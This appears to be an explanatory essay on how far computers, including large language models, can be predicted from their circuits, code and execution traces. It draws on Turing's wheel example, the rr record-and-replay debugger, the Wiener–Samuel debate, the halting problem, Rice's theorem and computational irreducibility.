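# How far digital computers can be predicted from their hardware, code and execution traces

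## What there is to read in a computer, and what predicting it means

A digital computer stores information as separate symbols, nowadays bits (zeros and ones), and changes them one step at a time by fixed rules. Engineers can read nearly everything that goes into one: the circuit diagrams, the code, the contents of the memory and, if somebody kept it, a step-by-step record of what the machine did. Many people conclude that computers are predictable, at least compared with brains or the weather, and this may be right for some computers and some questions. Testing it requires specifying what there is to read and what it means to predict a machine.

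### State, input and program

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing divided a computer into three parts. The store holds information. The executive unit carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers. The control ensures that instructions are carried out correctly and in the right order. In today's terms, the store is the memory, and the executive unit and the control together make up the processor.

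A program is a list of instructions, held in the store as numbers alongside the data. Turing's sample instruction, 6809430217, tells the machine to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 is the code for that operation. The control normally takes instructions in order, but some instructions make it jump elsewhere, either always or only on a condition. For example, an instruction can send it to position 6707 if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise let it carry straight on. Conditional jumps let a short program run for a very long time, because the machine can repeat the same few instructions until the condition changes. They also allow two runs of the same program to take different paths.

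The state of a machine is everything it has stored at one moment, written as a string of bits. That covers the program, the data and the place the control has reached. The input is whatever arrives from outside during a step, for instance a key press or a reading from a clock. The whole machine then comes down to one rule:

next state = F(state, input)

The processor's circuits determine F. The program is part of the state, so the formula has no separate term for it, and loading a different program changes what the computer does without changing F. An execution trace is a record of the states or instructions that a program passed through in one run. A machine is deterministic if the same starting state and the same full input always produce the same output.

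Turing used the term "discrete-state machines" for machines that jump from one definite state to another. He conceded that strictly speaking none exist, since everything physical moves continuously. Even a light switch passes through positions between on and off, though for most purposes one can ignore them. So F describes the computer as its designers meant it to work, and a hardware fault is a step that F does not describe.

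### A wheel, a lever and a lamp

Turing's own example has three states. A wheel clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, a lever worked from outside can hold it still, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. With q1, q2 and q3 for the positions, all of F fits in a small table, and so does the lamp:

| State now | Next state, lever off | Next state, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | dark |
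| q2 | q3 | q2 | dark |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | lit |

Suppose the wheel starts at q1 and somebody leaves the lever off for two seconds, pulls it for one, and leaves it off for two more. Looking up one entry per second gives this:

| Second | State | Lamp | Lever | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q1 | dark | off | q2 |
| 2 | q2 | dark | off | q3 |
| 3 | q3 | lit | on | q3 |
| 4 | q3 | lit | off | q1 |
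| 5 | q1 | dark | off | q2 |

This second table is an execution trace. Anyone who has the first table, the starting position and the list of lever positions can write out the trace without having the wheel itself. This is what Turing meant when he said that such machines can be predicted, an idea he compared with Laplace's view that the whole universe could be calculated.

Suppose an observer knows the first table and can see the lamp and the lever, which is off, but not the wheel. If the lamp is dark, the wheel could be at q1 or q2. The lamp will be lit in a second if the wheel is at q2 but not if it is at q1, so the observer can't predict the next step even though the machine is deterministic. Once the lamp lights, the observer knows the wheel is at q3 and can work out every later position as long as the lever stays in view. If the lever is hidden too, a lit lamp may stay lit or go out,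 and the observer again can't predict which. A machine is predictable if a given observer can answer a given question about what it will do before it does it. Predictability therefore depends on the observer and the question as well as the machine, whereas determinism depends on the machine alone.

The wheel is also misleadingly small. Turing put the number of possible states of the computer then working at Manchester at about 2^165,000, or roughly 10^50,000. To show why such numbers are so large, he imagined a person calculating on 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines and room for 30 digits a line. The paper holds 150,000 digits, each with ten possible values, so it has 10^150,000 possible states. He defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of its number of states. This is about 1.6 for the wheel and about 165,000 for the Manchester machine, or some 20 kilobytes,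 which is very little by present standards.

Nobody could print a table with 2^165,000 rows, but predicting one step doesn't require it. The circuits and the program together are a compact description of the table, and an engineer can work out any row from them. Questions about all the rows at once can be harder, because the engineer has only the description to read, and what it implies about the whole table may be far from obvious.

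### A short program and a large file

A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, rather than on the instructions in its code. The network performs a great many multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear functions in between. The weights come from training, which adjusts them automatically using examples, rather than from a programmer. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and on disk it consists of a short program and a large file of weights.

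The program can be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, wrote one in 200 lines of plain Python, including the code for training. Karpathy's older program, llama2.c, runs models of the Llama 2 family with up to about 7 billion weights in 700 lines of C, according to SourceForge's *llama2 c.mirror*. A competent programmer can read 700 lines in an afternoon. But the same 700 lines run both a toy model and one with 7 billion weights, so whatever makes the two models behave differently is in the file that holds the weights.

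The files are big. Llama 70B takes up 140 gigabytes because each of its 70 billion weights is a two-byte number, as the developer Simon Willison (2023) noted. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its predecessor has the same number, and Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists four bits per weight. The predecessor's weights therefore take up around 1.4 terabytes, about 68 million times the store of the Manchester machine.

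Such a model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. A forward pass computes the network's output from its input once, using fixed weights. The input is the list of tokens so far, and the output is a score for every token in the vocabulary for how well it fits as the next token. In Kimi K3, the computation runs through 93 layers. For each token, it uses only 16 of 896 blocks of weights, called experts, so about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights take part.

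The program then has to choose a token. It usually turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random, with a setting called the sampling temperature, T, that controls how adventurous the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 they are 87, 12 and 2 per cent (rounded), and as T goes to zero the top token's probability approaches 100 per cent. Moonshot ran its published tests of Kimi K3 at T = 1. After the draw, the program adds the chosen token to the list and runs another forward pass, repeating this until the text ends.

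Programs that use random numbers usually still follow the rule that F fixes the next state. Most get these numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the seed is part of the state. In *microgpt*, Karpathy sets it to 42 near the top of the source file. If the numbers come from a physical source of noise instead, they count as input, and the rule still holds. An onlooker can't normally tell which kind of source a machine is using. Turing pointed out that a machine can produce much the same effect as a random element by making its choices depend on the digits of π.

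### Four things that "predicting" can mean

Someone who calls a computer predictable may have any of four tasks in mind, and they come apart even for the wheel.

One is replay, which means running a recorded execution again so that every step comes out exactly as before. Replaying the wheel requires the table, the starting position and the record of the lever. Replaying a language model's run requires the program, the weights, the prompt, the seed and whatever else affected the arithmetic. An investigator wants replay after an accident, but by itself it gives no information about a run with different input.

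Predicting a run without performing it also requires a shortcut. If the wheel starts at q1 with the lever off, its position after n seconds depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 3. A million leaves remainder 1, so the wheel will be at q2 after a million seconds, and one division has replaced a million clicks. This shortcut exists because the wheel's behavior is simple and someone noticed the pattern. Without a shortcut, one can still run a copy ahead of time. Turing observed that a digital computer can do the predicting if it is fast enough and has enough storage. Engineers do this whenever they test software before release. Such testing is very useful, but it still requires a machine to carry out the run, and the engineers must know the inputs in advance.

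The third task is to guarantee a property on all inputs. For the wheel, one such property is that once the lamp goes out, it stays dark for at least two seconds. The lamp can go out only when the wheel moves from q3 to q1, and from q1 the wheel can only stay put or move to q2, where the lamp is also dark. This argument covers every possible sequence of lever positions, of any length, and requires checking only two rows of the table. The observer who could see only the lamp, and could not say what it would do next, can still rely on this guarantee. A property can therefore be guaranteed without predicting particular runs, but this requires some way of reasoning about all inputs together, because trying them one by one soon becomes infeasible. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 10^52 prompts of just ten tokens, and Kimi K3 accepts prompts of more than a million tokens.

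People will often accept an estimate of how frequently a machine fails. Suppose a lit lamp counts as a failure, and somebody tosses a coin every second to decide whether to pull the lever. In the long run the lamp is lit a third of the time. If they toss the coin only when the lamp is lit, and otherwise leave the lever alone, the figure rises to a half, although the wheel is unchanged. A failure rate depends on both the machine and how it is used, so an estimate made under one pattern of use may be badly wrong under another.

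### Three kinds of transparency

People who say they can "see inside" a computer may likewise mean different things. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2019) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the code ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For the wheel, the algorithm is "count to three and start again, pausing when the lever is on", the code is whatever table or mechanism does the counting, and the run is what the wheel did on a particular afternoon, including any click at which a worn tooth slipped.

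Creel argues that each of these can be present without the others. For example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate but did not fully understand their code. When they computed the same model with both packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had been unaware of. On telescopes that balloons carry to high altitude, cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data. Someone who understood both the algorithm and every line of the code would still predict such a run wrongly, and would find the cause only by examining the stored data and the hardware from that flight.

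On Creel's account, structural transparency requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result, which takes more than being able to read the code. Following one run from start to finish is not enough either, because that run may have taken the easiest path through the program, such as one that stops immediately with an error message. A trace is good evidence about the run it records, but how much it reveals about the code, let alone the algorithm, depends on the program. Creel thinks that one can often follow every step of a trained network's arithmetic and still not know what algorithm the network has learned.

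## The case that code and records make a computer predictable

Predicting a computer requires a list of bits, whereas Laplace's observer would need the position and velocity of every particle in the universe. Turing thought predicting a computer was "rather nearer to practicability", mainly because small errors do not grow in a discrete-state machine as they can in the physical world. He regarded this as an essential property of such machines. In the physical world, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. An error of that size would reach 11 metres after 40 steps if it doubled at every step.

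The wider case for predictability has no single author, but one can put it together from six premises. The first three are Turing's.

1. A computer jumps from one definite state to another, and its last state and its input determine the next.
2. Small errors in the state do not grow as the machine runs.
3. Given the table for the machine, one can calculate what it will do.
4. A processor that receives the same inputs again will do the same thing again, so a record of the inputs is enough to reproduce a run. O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues, in *To Catch a Failure*, describe this as the idea behind their debugging tool, rr.
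5. One can copy a program on a digital computer perfectly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, contrasts computers on this point with brains, which nobody may ever be able to copy.
6. Nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, unless it malfunctions. Arthur Samuel of IBM argued this in 1960.

The argument concludes that anyone with the circuit diagrams, the code and the records can predict the machine. Most of its premises hold up well, at least with some conditions. The step from them to the conclusion is harder to justify, because it depends on what "predict" means.

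### Why small errors stay small

The physical basis of the second premise is that each logic gate cleans up the signal it receives. A gate is a small circuit that computes, for example, whether both of its inputs are 1, and it represents 0 and 1 by voltages. In the 5-volt chips that were standard in the 1970s, manufacturers guaranteed that a gate would put out at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate accepted anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. A disturbance of less than 0.4 volts on the wire between them therefore made no difference, and the second gate put out a fresh voltage within the stricter limits. Ten disturbances of 0.3 volts at ten successive gates do not add up to 3 volts, because each gate removes the one before it. (A disturbance big enough to turn a 0 into a 1 is a hardware fault.)

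Turing added that even for real machines, reasonably accurate knowledge of the state at one moment gives reasonably accurate knowledge any number of steps later. This is true of voltages and wheel positions. An observer who misjudges the angle of Turing's wheel by five degrees still knows which of the three positions it is in, and can predict its position a million clicks later.

A digital computer is stable against small physical errors but can be extremely sensitive to small logical ones. Suppose an observer has every bit of a computer's store correct except one, and believes that position 4505 contains 0 when it contains 1. At the next instruction that tests that position, the observer's calculation and the real machine take different paths, and may have very little in common afterwards. The observer therefore needs an exact list of the bits, which is feasible if engineers can read out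 and copy the machine's memory.

### Recording a run and playing it back

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a huge number of automated tests, and some of them fail only occasionally. These failures are hard to investigate because the test usually passes when it is run again. Mozilla's developers built rr to record tests as they ran and save the recording of any run that failed.

Recording every step a program takes would require far too much space. *Deterministic Record-and-Replay*, by Quinn and Alvaro, gives the example of a program that runs for ten minutes on a 2-gigahertz processor. At one instruction per clock tick, it executes 1.2 trillion instructions. Storing an eight-byte address for each would take 9.6 terabytes, without recording any data. The article prints 1.2 terabytes, which seems to leave out the multiplication by eight.

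rr avoids this by recording only what the processor could not recompute. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) draws a boundary between the program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most input crosses this boundary through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to read a file, say, or receive data from the network. For each call, rr saves the result and whatever the kernel wrote into the program's memory. It also saves the moments at which signals interrupted the program. Many programs consist of several threads, which can run at the same time on different processor cores. If two threads then write to the same place in memory, the result can depend on which writes first. To prevent this, rr runs one thread at a time and records each switch. A few processor instructions, such as the one that reads a clock counter,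 also give results that the program's state does not determine, so rr records those results or keeps the program from using the instructions.

To replay the run, rr restores the starting memory and lets the processor execute the program again. When the program reaches a system call, rr skips the call and fills in the saved result. For example, a program that reads a file gets the same bytes as before, even though the file isn't opened during the replay.

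Interruptions are harder to replay, because they must arrive at exactly the same instruction as the first time. O'Callahan and colleagues wanted to count instructions, but the counters in Intel's chips counted them unreliably. For example, an instruction that the processor had to restart might be counted twice. They found one reliable counter, which counts conditional jumps. This count, together with the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal stores), almost always identifies a unique point in the run.

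How long recording and replay take depends heavily on the program. The figures below, from the 2017 tests, give these times as multiples of the normal running time. The JavaScript benchmark runs for a fixed time, so its figures are based on its scores.

| Task | Normal time | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a folder of 15,200 files | 1.04 s | 1.49× | 0.72× |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 23.74 s | 1.49× | 1.01× |
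| Network test of the Samba file server | 31.75 s | 1.57× | 1.23× |
| JavaScript benchmark | 32.73 s | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| Building a program with eight parallel jobs | 20.99 s | 7.85× | 11.93× |

Replaying a file copy is faster than the original run because replay skips most of the disk work. The parallel build performs badly. It starts 2,430 mostly short-lived processes, and confining them to one core makes them take 3.36 times as long even without rr. The Firefox tests produced 0.79 megabytes of compressed records per second, excluding copies of the program's own files. Ten minutes at that rate would produce about half a gigabyte, some 20,000 times less than the list of instruction addresses.

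### From a wrong value back to its cause

The project's own page, rr, shows what a developer can do with such a recording. A developer examining how Firefox lays out a web page finds a rectangle with a width of 12,000, which the developer knows is wrong. The developer sets the debugger to watch the memory that holds the width, then runs the program backwards. The program stops at a line in a function called SetRect, where the width changed from 11,220 to 12,000. The developer can now look at where SetRect got the new rectangle, set another watch there and go back further.

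To go back, rr restores a checkpoint of the program that it saved earlier in the replay, then runs forward to the point wanted. It cannot run the processor in reverse because the rule F gives the next state but often does not determine the previous one. Turing's wheel, for example, may be at q1 because it has just moved from q3, or because it was at q1 and the lever held it there. Restoring a checkpoint works because the second pass is certain to match the first. Even the addresses of objects in memory stay the same, so the developer's notes remain valid from one replay to the next.

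This strongly supports the fourth premise. Programs like Firefox have millions of lines of code, and their developers can still trace a wrong number to the instruction that wrote it. But the developer had to know that 12,000 was wrong, because the recording contains the value and its history without marking the value as a mistake.

The premise also requires a complete record, because one missed input can send the replay off course; O'Callahan and colleagues describe programs as "very chaotic" in this respect. Some memory effects cannot occur under rr because it keeps all threads on one core. When threads run on several cores, one core's changes to memory may become visible to another in an unexpected order. *OmniLink* (2026), which presents a method for testing programs with many simultaneous activities, reports that rr replayed randomised tests on every system examined, apart from these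 memory effects. The 2017 version of rr also blocked programs from using the graphics processor directly, because rr could not record what that chip wrote into shared memory. Large neural networks usually run on graphics processors or similar chips.

The recorder must also be running when the failure happens. Once the developers had recorded a Firefox failure with rr, they could repeat it at will, but some failures did not reappear in as many as 100,000 attempts. This was partly because rr changes the order in which threads run. The developers later added a "chaos mode", which randomises that order to provoke more failures.

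### Copying the machine

A recording repeats a past run, but a copy of the program and its state can also be used to try new ones. Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, describes present AI as "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible". A user who dislikes a language model's poem can go back and get another, or a thousand more. Aaronson doubts that people can be rewound and repeated in this way. Bits can be copied perfectly, but quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state, and whether copying a person would require copying such states is an open question.

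In the 2013 essay, Aaronson observed that there seems to be no practical difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of that person, since both would respond to every situation in the same way. Similarly, any program can be perfectly predicted by running the same program on another computer. But doing so gives no insight into the program and may save no time. A copy of a chess program can show how the program will reply to a given move, but not which move its opponent will make.

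Aaronson's standard of predictability is also looser than the everyday one. A system counts as predictable if any technology allowed by the laws of physics could give accurate probabilities for its behaviour without destroying it. An ordinary computer with a random-number generator meets this standard, and Aaronson uses such a computer as the benchmark for asking whether brains are predictable. The standard suits a question about physics, but someone who has a deadline, or who can use a language model only through a website without access to its weights, may still be unable to predict the system.

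### Circuits, design and goals

People who play against a chess computer predict its moves, usually without having a copy of it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances they can take to do this. A player who takes the physical stance works out the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. A player who takes the design stance relies on knowing how the program works and assumes that the hardware will work properly. A player who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as having goals and information, and asks what the most rational move would be.

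Suppose a chess computer can take an undefended queen. To predict its move, an engineer taking the physical stance would have to follow voltages through a vast number of steps. A programmer taking the design stance would work through the search procedure and the formula that scores positions. A player taking the intentional stance can see in a second that the computer will probably take the queen. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict in practice from the physical or design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was to look for the computer's best move.

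This is a problem for the argument from code and records, because the quickest prediction used neither the computer's circuits nor its program. That prediction is less secure than a calculation, since it assumes that the program plays well, and a bug or an odd scoring formula could make the computer leave the queen alone. The method also becomes less useful as the program gets stronger, because it requires finding the best move, and a player who could always do that would play as well as the program does. A weaker player can predict that a much better program will win but have little idea how.

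### What "putting in" means

The idea that a computer cannot surprise its makers is older than electronic computers. In a passage that Turing later quoted, Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

One version of this argument is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he calculated what they would do hastily and carelessly, or didn't calculate it at all. He attributed the opposite view to the assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He wrote that this assumption is often useful but false. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even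 though the rules determine the answer.

Turing does not dispute the first three premises in his reply. He would have been surprised less often if he had taken more care and had more time, and a defender of predictability can fairly blame his calculations. But an observer who can predict a machine differs from one who can't in how much calculation they do.

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, and Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed about the same question. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People took this to mean that machines must always remain under human control, and Wiener thought it made them complacent. His main example was checkers. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the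 pieces gained and the freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also goes through the record of earlier games and adjusts these weights towards those that would have fitted the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them.

Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel had unusual authority on this because he knew both the machine's operations and the program that ran on it. According to the biography *Arthur Lee Samuel*,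 early IBM computers had logical instructions because he had asked for them.

Samuel did not change his mind in later years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier and calmer paper of Wiener's, wrote that Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified. He endorsed that paper's remark that the dangers of machines are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

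Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about how machines work than their tone suggests. Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but he denied that they would necessarily do so in less time than the machine took to act, or even within a given number of generations. Samuel's claim was about where the output comes from, and he was right, because the factors, the learning rule and the games determined the final weights of the checkers program. But he had not chosen those weights and could not have listed them before the program found them. So he "put in" the winning moves in the sense that he supplied everything that determined them, but not in the sense that he knew what he had supplied.

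Wiener's point about time has some support from practice. O'Callahan says that a developer may spend a day or even weeks working through a single recording, while the Firefox tests in the table took 24 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a browser test, but it would matter a great deal if the program had been trading shares or steering a car. Samuel's side can answer that in many cases people could study the program before connecting it to anything important, or make it wait for approval. Wiener doubted that this would be enough, because people can only stop a machine in time if they know that something is going wrong. He imagined a computer that runs a bottle factory for maximum output. Nothing malfunctions and the computer follows the owner's instructions, but the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

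### Which kinds of prediction follow

Of the four tasks that "predicting" can mean, the premises fully guarantee only replay, and only if someone recorded every relevant input. The Firefox developer can watch the width change to 12,000 as often as necessary. But replay depends on the same instructions running in the same order, so once the developer repairs the code, the recording no longer fits the program and can't show whether the repair works in a new run.

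If the premises hold, a developer can predict a new run by running a copy first, as long as they know which web page the user will open and can supply the other inputs. The premises don't give the developer a shortcut like the one for Turing's wheel.

Unless recordings cover every case, they cannot guarantee that no web page will ever produce a wrong width. A proof of this could start from the code, and engineers have carried out such proofs for some programs by formal verification. The proof would also need a specification, written by people, that defines which widths are wrong.

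Failure rates are easier to predict. If the developer picks 1,000 pages at random from a large collection and copies of the browser get 30 wrong, the failure rate for that collection is about 3 per cent, give or take one percentage point. The rate for the pages that users actually visit may differ.

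## What mathematics rules out, and what it leaves open

Mathematicians have proved that no tool can predict from code what every program will do, and that some less ambitious tools would be too slow to be useful. These results limit the shortcuts and guarantees such tools can offer. The proofs are short, but people disagree about what they imply for any particular program.

### Whether a program stops

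Turing proved in 1936 that no checker H can take the text of any program P and any input x, always finish, and correctly output whether P "stops" or "runs forever" on x. A modern version of the proof has four steps.

1. Write a program D whose input is the text of some program P.
2. D uses H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.
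4. Run D on the text of D. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.

D consists of H and a few extra lines, so anyone who had H could write D. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. This question, known as the halting problem, was among the first examples.

The proof shows only that every checker fails on some program, and a different checker may handle that program correctly. For example, if a faulty checker outputs "runs forever" for D, anyone who reads D's few lines can see that D will stop. The question is always decidable for one fixed program with one fixed input, because either a program that just prints "stops" or one that just prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

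It can still be extremely hard to tell whether a single program will stop. Let S(n) be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, is true if and only if the divisors of n never add up to more than S(n) + e^S(n) · ln S(n). A short program can test n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping at the first exception. For years nobody knew whether such a program would stop, though anyone could read its code. In November 2026 Anthropic proved a generalised form of the hypothesis, as Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), so the program runs forever.

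Even this kind of effort can fail for some programs. For example, a program could derive theorems from the standard axioms of set theory, one after another, and stop if it reaches a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

### From stopping to any other behaviour

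In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No checker can decide such a property for every program.

Suppose a checker could read any program and decide whether at least one input makes it output 12,000, the wrong width in the Firefox example. For any program P and input x, we could write a new program W that ignores its own input, runs P on x, discards the result, and then outputs 12,000. W outputs 12,000 on every input if P stops on x, and never outputs anything if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P stops on x, without running W. No program can do this for every P and x, so the checker cannot exist.

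The proof also works for other properties if we replace "output 12,000" with "do whatever Q does", where Q is any program that has the property. This assumes that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. If such a program has it, the same argument applies to the opposite property.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program has at most 100 states, which another program can easily decide. The theorem also does not cover questions with a time limit. We can decide whether P outputs 12,000 within a million steps, given a particular web page as input, by running P for that many steps and checking.

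A checker for arbitrary programs must therefore sometimes be wrong, fail to finish, or give up. Engineers often choose to let it give up. The Java compiler rejects any program that might use a variable before giving it a value, so it also rejects some that never would. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the rejected lines.

### Machines with finite memory

These proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of storage has 2^n possible states. If it receives no new input, then within 2^n steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state. Since F fixes the next state, a machine that returns to an earlier state loops forever. Running the machine for 2^n steps is therefore enough to decide whether it ever stops.

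The observer can detect a loop without storing a list of the states by running two copies of the machine, one at twice the speed of the other. If both copies are ever in the same state after they start, the machine is in a loop.

In practice this rarely helps, because 2^n is so large. A counter with only 100 bits, about 13 bytes, that adds 1 until every bit is 1 and then stops would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The Manchester machine had 165,000 bits. Many programs stop or start repeating much sooner than the worst case, but someone who has waited a week for a program to stop can't tell from the waiting alone whether it will stop in another week or never stop.

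Determining whether a finite computer will stop can take an impractical amount of time, but the memory required is modest by comparison. Running two copies of the computer to check takes only about twice its memory. Even checking every possible sequence of inputs takes only about n² bits for a computer with n bits of memory, by a theorem that Walter Savitch proved in 1970. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the obstacle as one of size, because establishing a property of a finite computer would take a much larger computer, which would need a larger one still.

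### No general fast-forward

Running a program for t steps answers any question about what it does within those steps. An observer might want a tool that gets the same answer sooner, for any program.

Suppose such a tool exists and always needs at most t/2 steps. We could then write a program E that takes the text of a program P as input. If the text has n characters, E sets t to 2^n, uses the tool to find what P would output on its own text within t steps, and then outputs something different. The rest of E's work fits in the remaining t/2 steps if the text is long enough, and we can add blank lines to lengthen it. When E is given its own text, it finishes within t steps, so the tool must find E's output. But E outputs something different from what the tool finds, so the tool can't exist.

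This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. In its usual form, it concerns two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for inputs of length n. If f(n) · log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n), some problem can be solved within g(n) steps but not within f(n). For example, a Turing machine can solve some problems within n³ steps but not within n², whatever method it uses.

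The theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption. It is about steps rather than seconds, so it does not rule out Turing's remedy of running the program on a faster machine. It also allows for shortcuts for particular programs, such as dividing by three to predict the wheel. E is an artificial program written to defeat the tool, and its existence does not show whether a browser or a payroll system has a shortcut.

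### Irreducible details and predictable outlines

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to go through its steps. He proposed that such processes are common, even in very simple systems.

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell takes a new value at each step depending on itself and its two neighbours. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. If the row starts with a single 1, then after n steps the cell x places from the centre can be 1 only if n + x is even and x is between −n and n. Such a cell is 1 exactly when the binary form of n has a 1 in every place where the binary form of k = (n + x)/2 does. For a million steps, this test takes 20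 comparisons of digits instead of a million updates of the row.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated than Rule 90. A cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 while the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Starting from a single 1, the rule produces a central column that looks random. Wolfram found no formula like the one for Rule 90, and in 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether a substantial shortcut exists. Claims that a system is irreducible are often conjectures based on people's failure to find a shortcut.

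A system's coarser features may be predictable even if there is no shortcut to its details. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks and replaced each block with a single cell. They then looked for a rule for these new cells that gave the same result as running the original automaton and grouping its cells afterwards. They found one for 240 of the 256 simplest automata, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation and so has no general shortcut for its details. They found none for the other 16, which included Rule 30.

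Similarly, engineers can often predict what ordinary software will produce without predicting each step. For example, they can predict that a sorting program's output will be in order without predicting any of its swaps. How much this helps depends on the question. If a program decides loan applications, an applicant who knows that it refuses about a tenth of them still can't tell whether it will refuse theirs.

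### A computer that predicts itself

So far the observer has been outside the machine. The philosopher Karl Popper asked in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) whether a calculating machine could predict all of its own future states if it obeyed strictly deterministic laws and was given complete information about them. He argued that it could not, partly because it can never hold an up-to-date description of itself. Storing a description of its present state in memory changes that state, so the description is already out of date, and correcting it changes the state again. Popper compared this to the novel *Tristram Shandy*, whose narrator writes his life story more slowly than he lives it.

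Time limits a machine's ability to predict itself more than room for a description does, since programs can contain or print their own text. If a machine predicts itself by running a copy, the copy must also run a copy, and so on, so the machine never produces its prediction ahead of time. Feedback is another obstacle. If somebody asks a machine that can output only "yes" or "no" whether its next output will be "no", either answer will be false.

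The result, which Popper took as support for indeterminism, limits only predictions made from inside the machine. A second computer can still predict the machine's behavior by running a copy ahead of time, as long as it doesn't send the machine its prediction.

### The cost of searching every input

An engineer who wants a guarantee that no input leads to a forbidden output can give the program a time limit, which makes the question decidable. There are usually far too many inputs to try, so engineers often translate the question into a logical formula with one true-or-false variable for each input bit and each intermediate result. Some setting of the variables makes the formula true if and only if some input leads to the forbidden output.

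3-SAT is the standard version of this problem. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three variables, such as "a or b or not c". A proposed setting can be checked quickly, just as running the program once confirms that an input is bad. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps such as n² or n⁵. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, because a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

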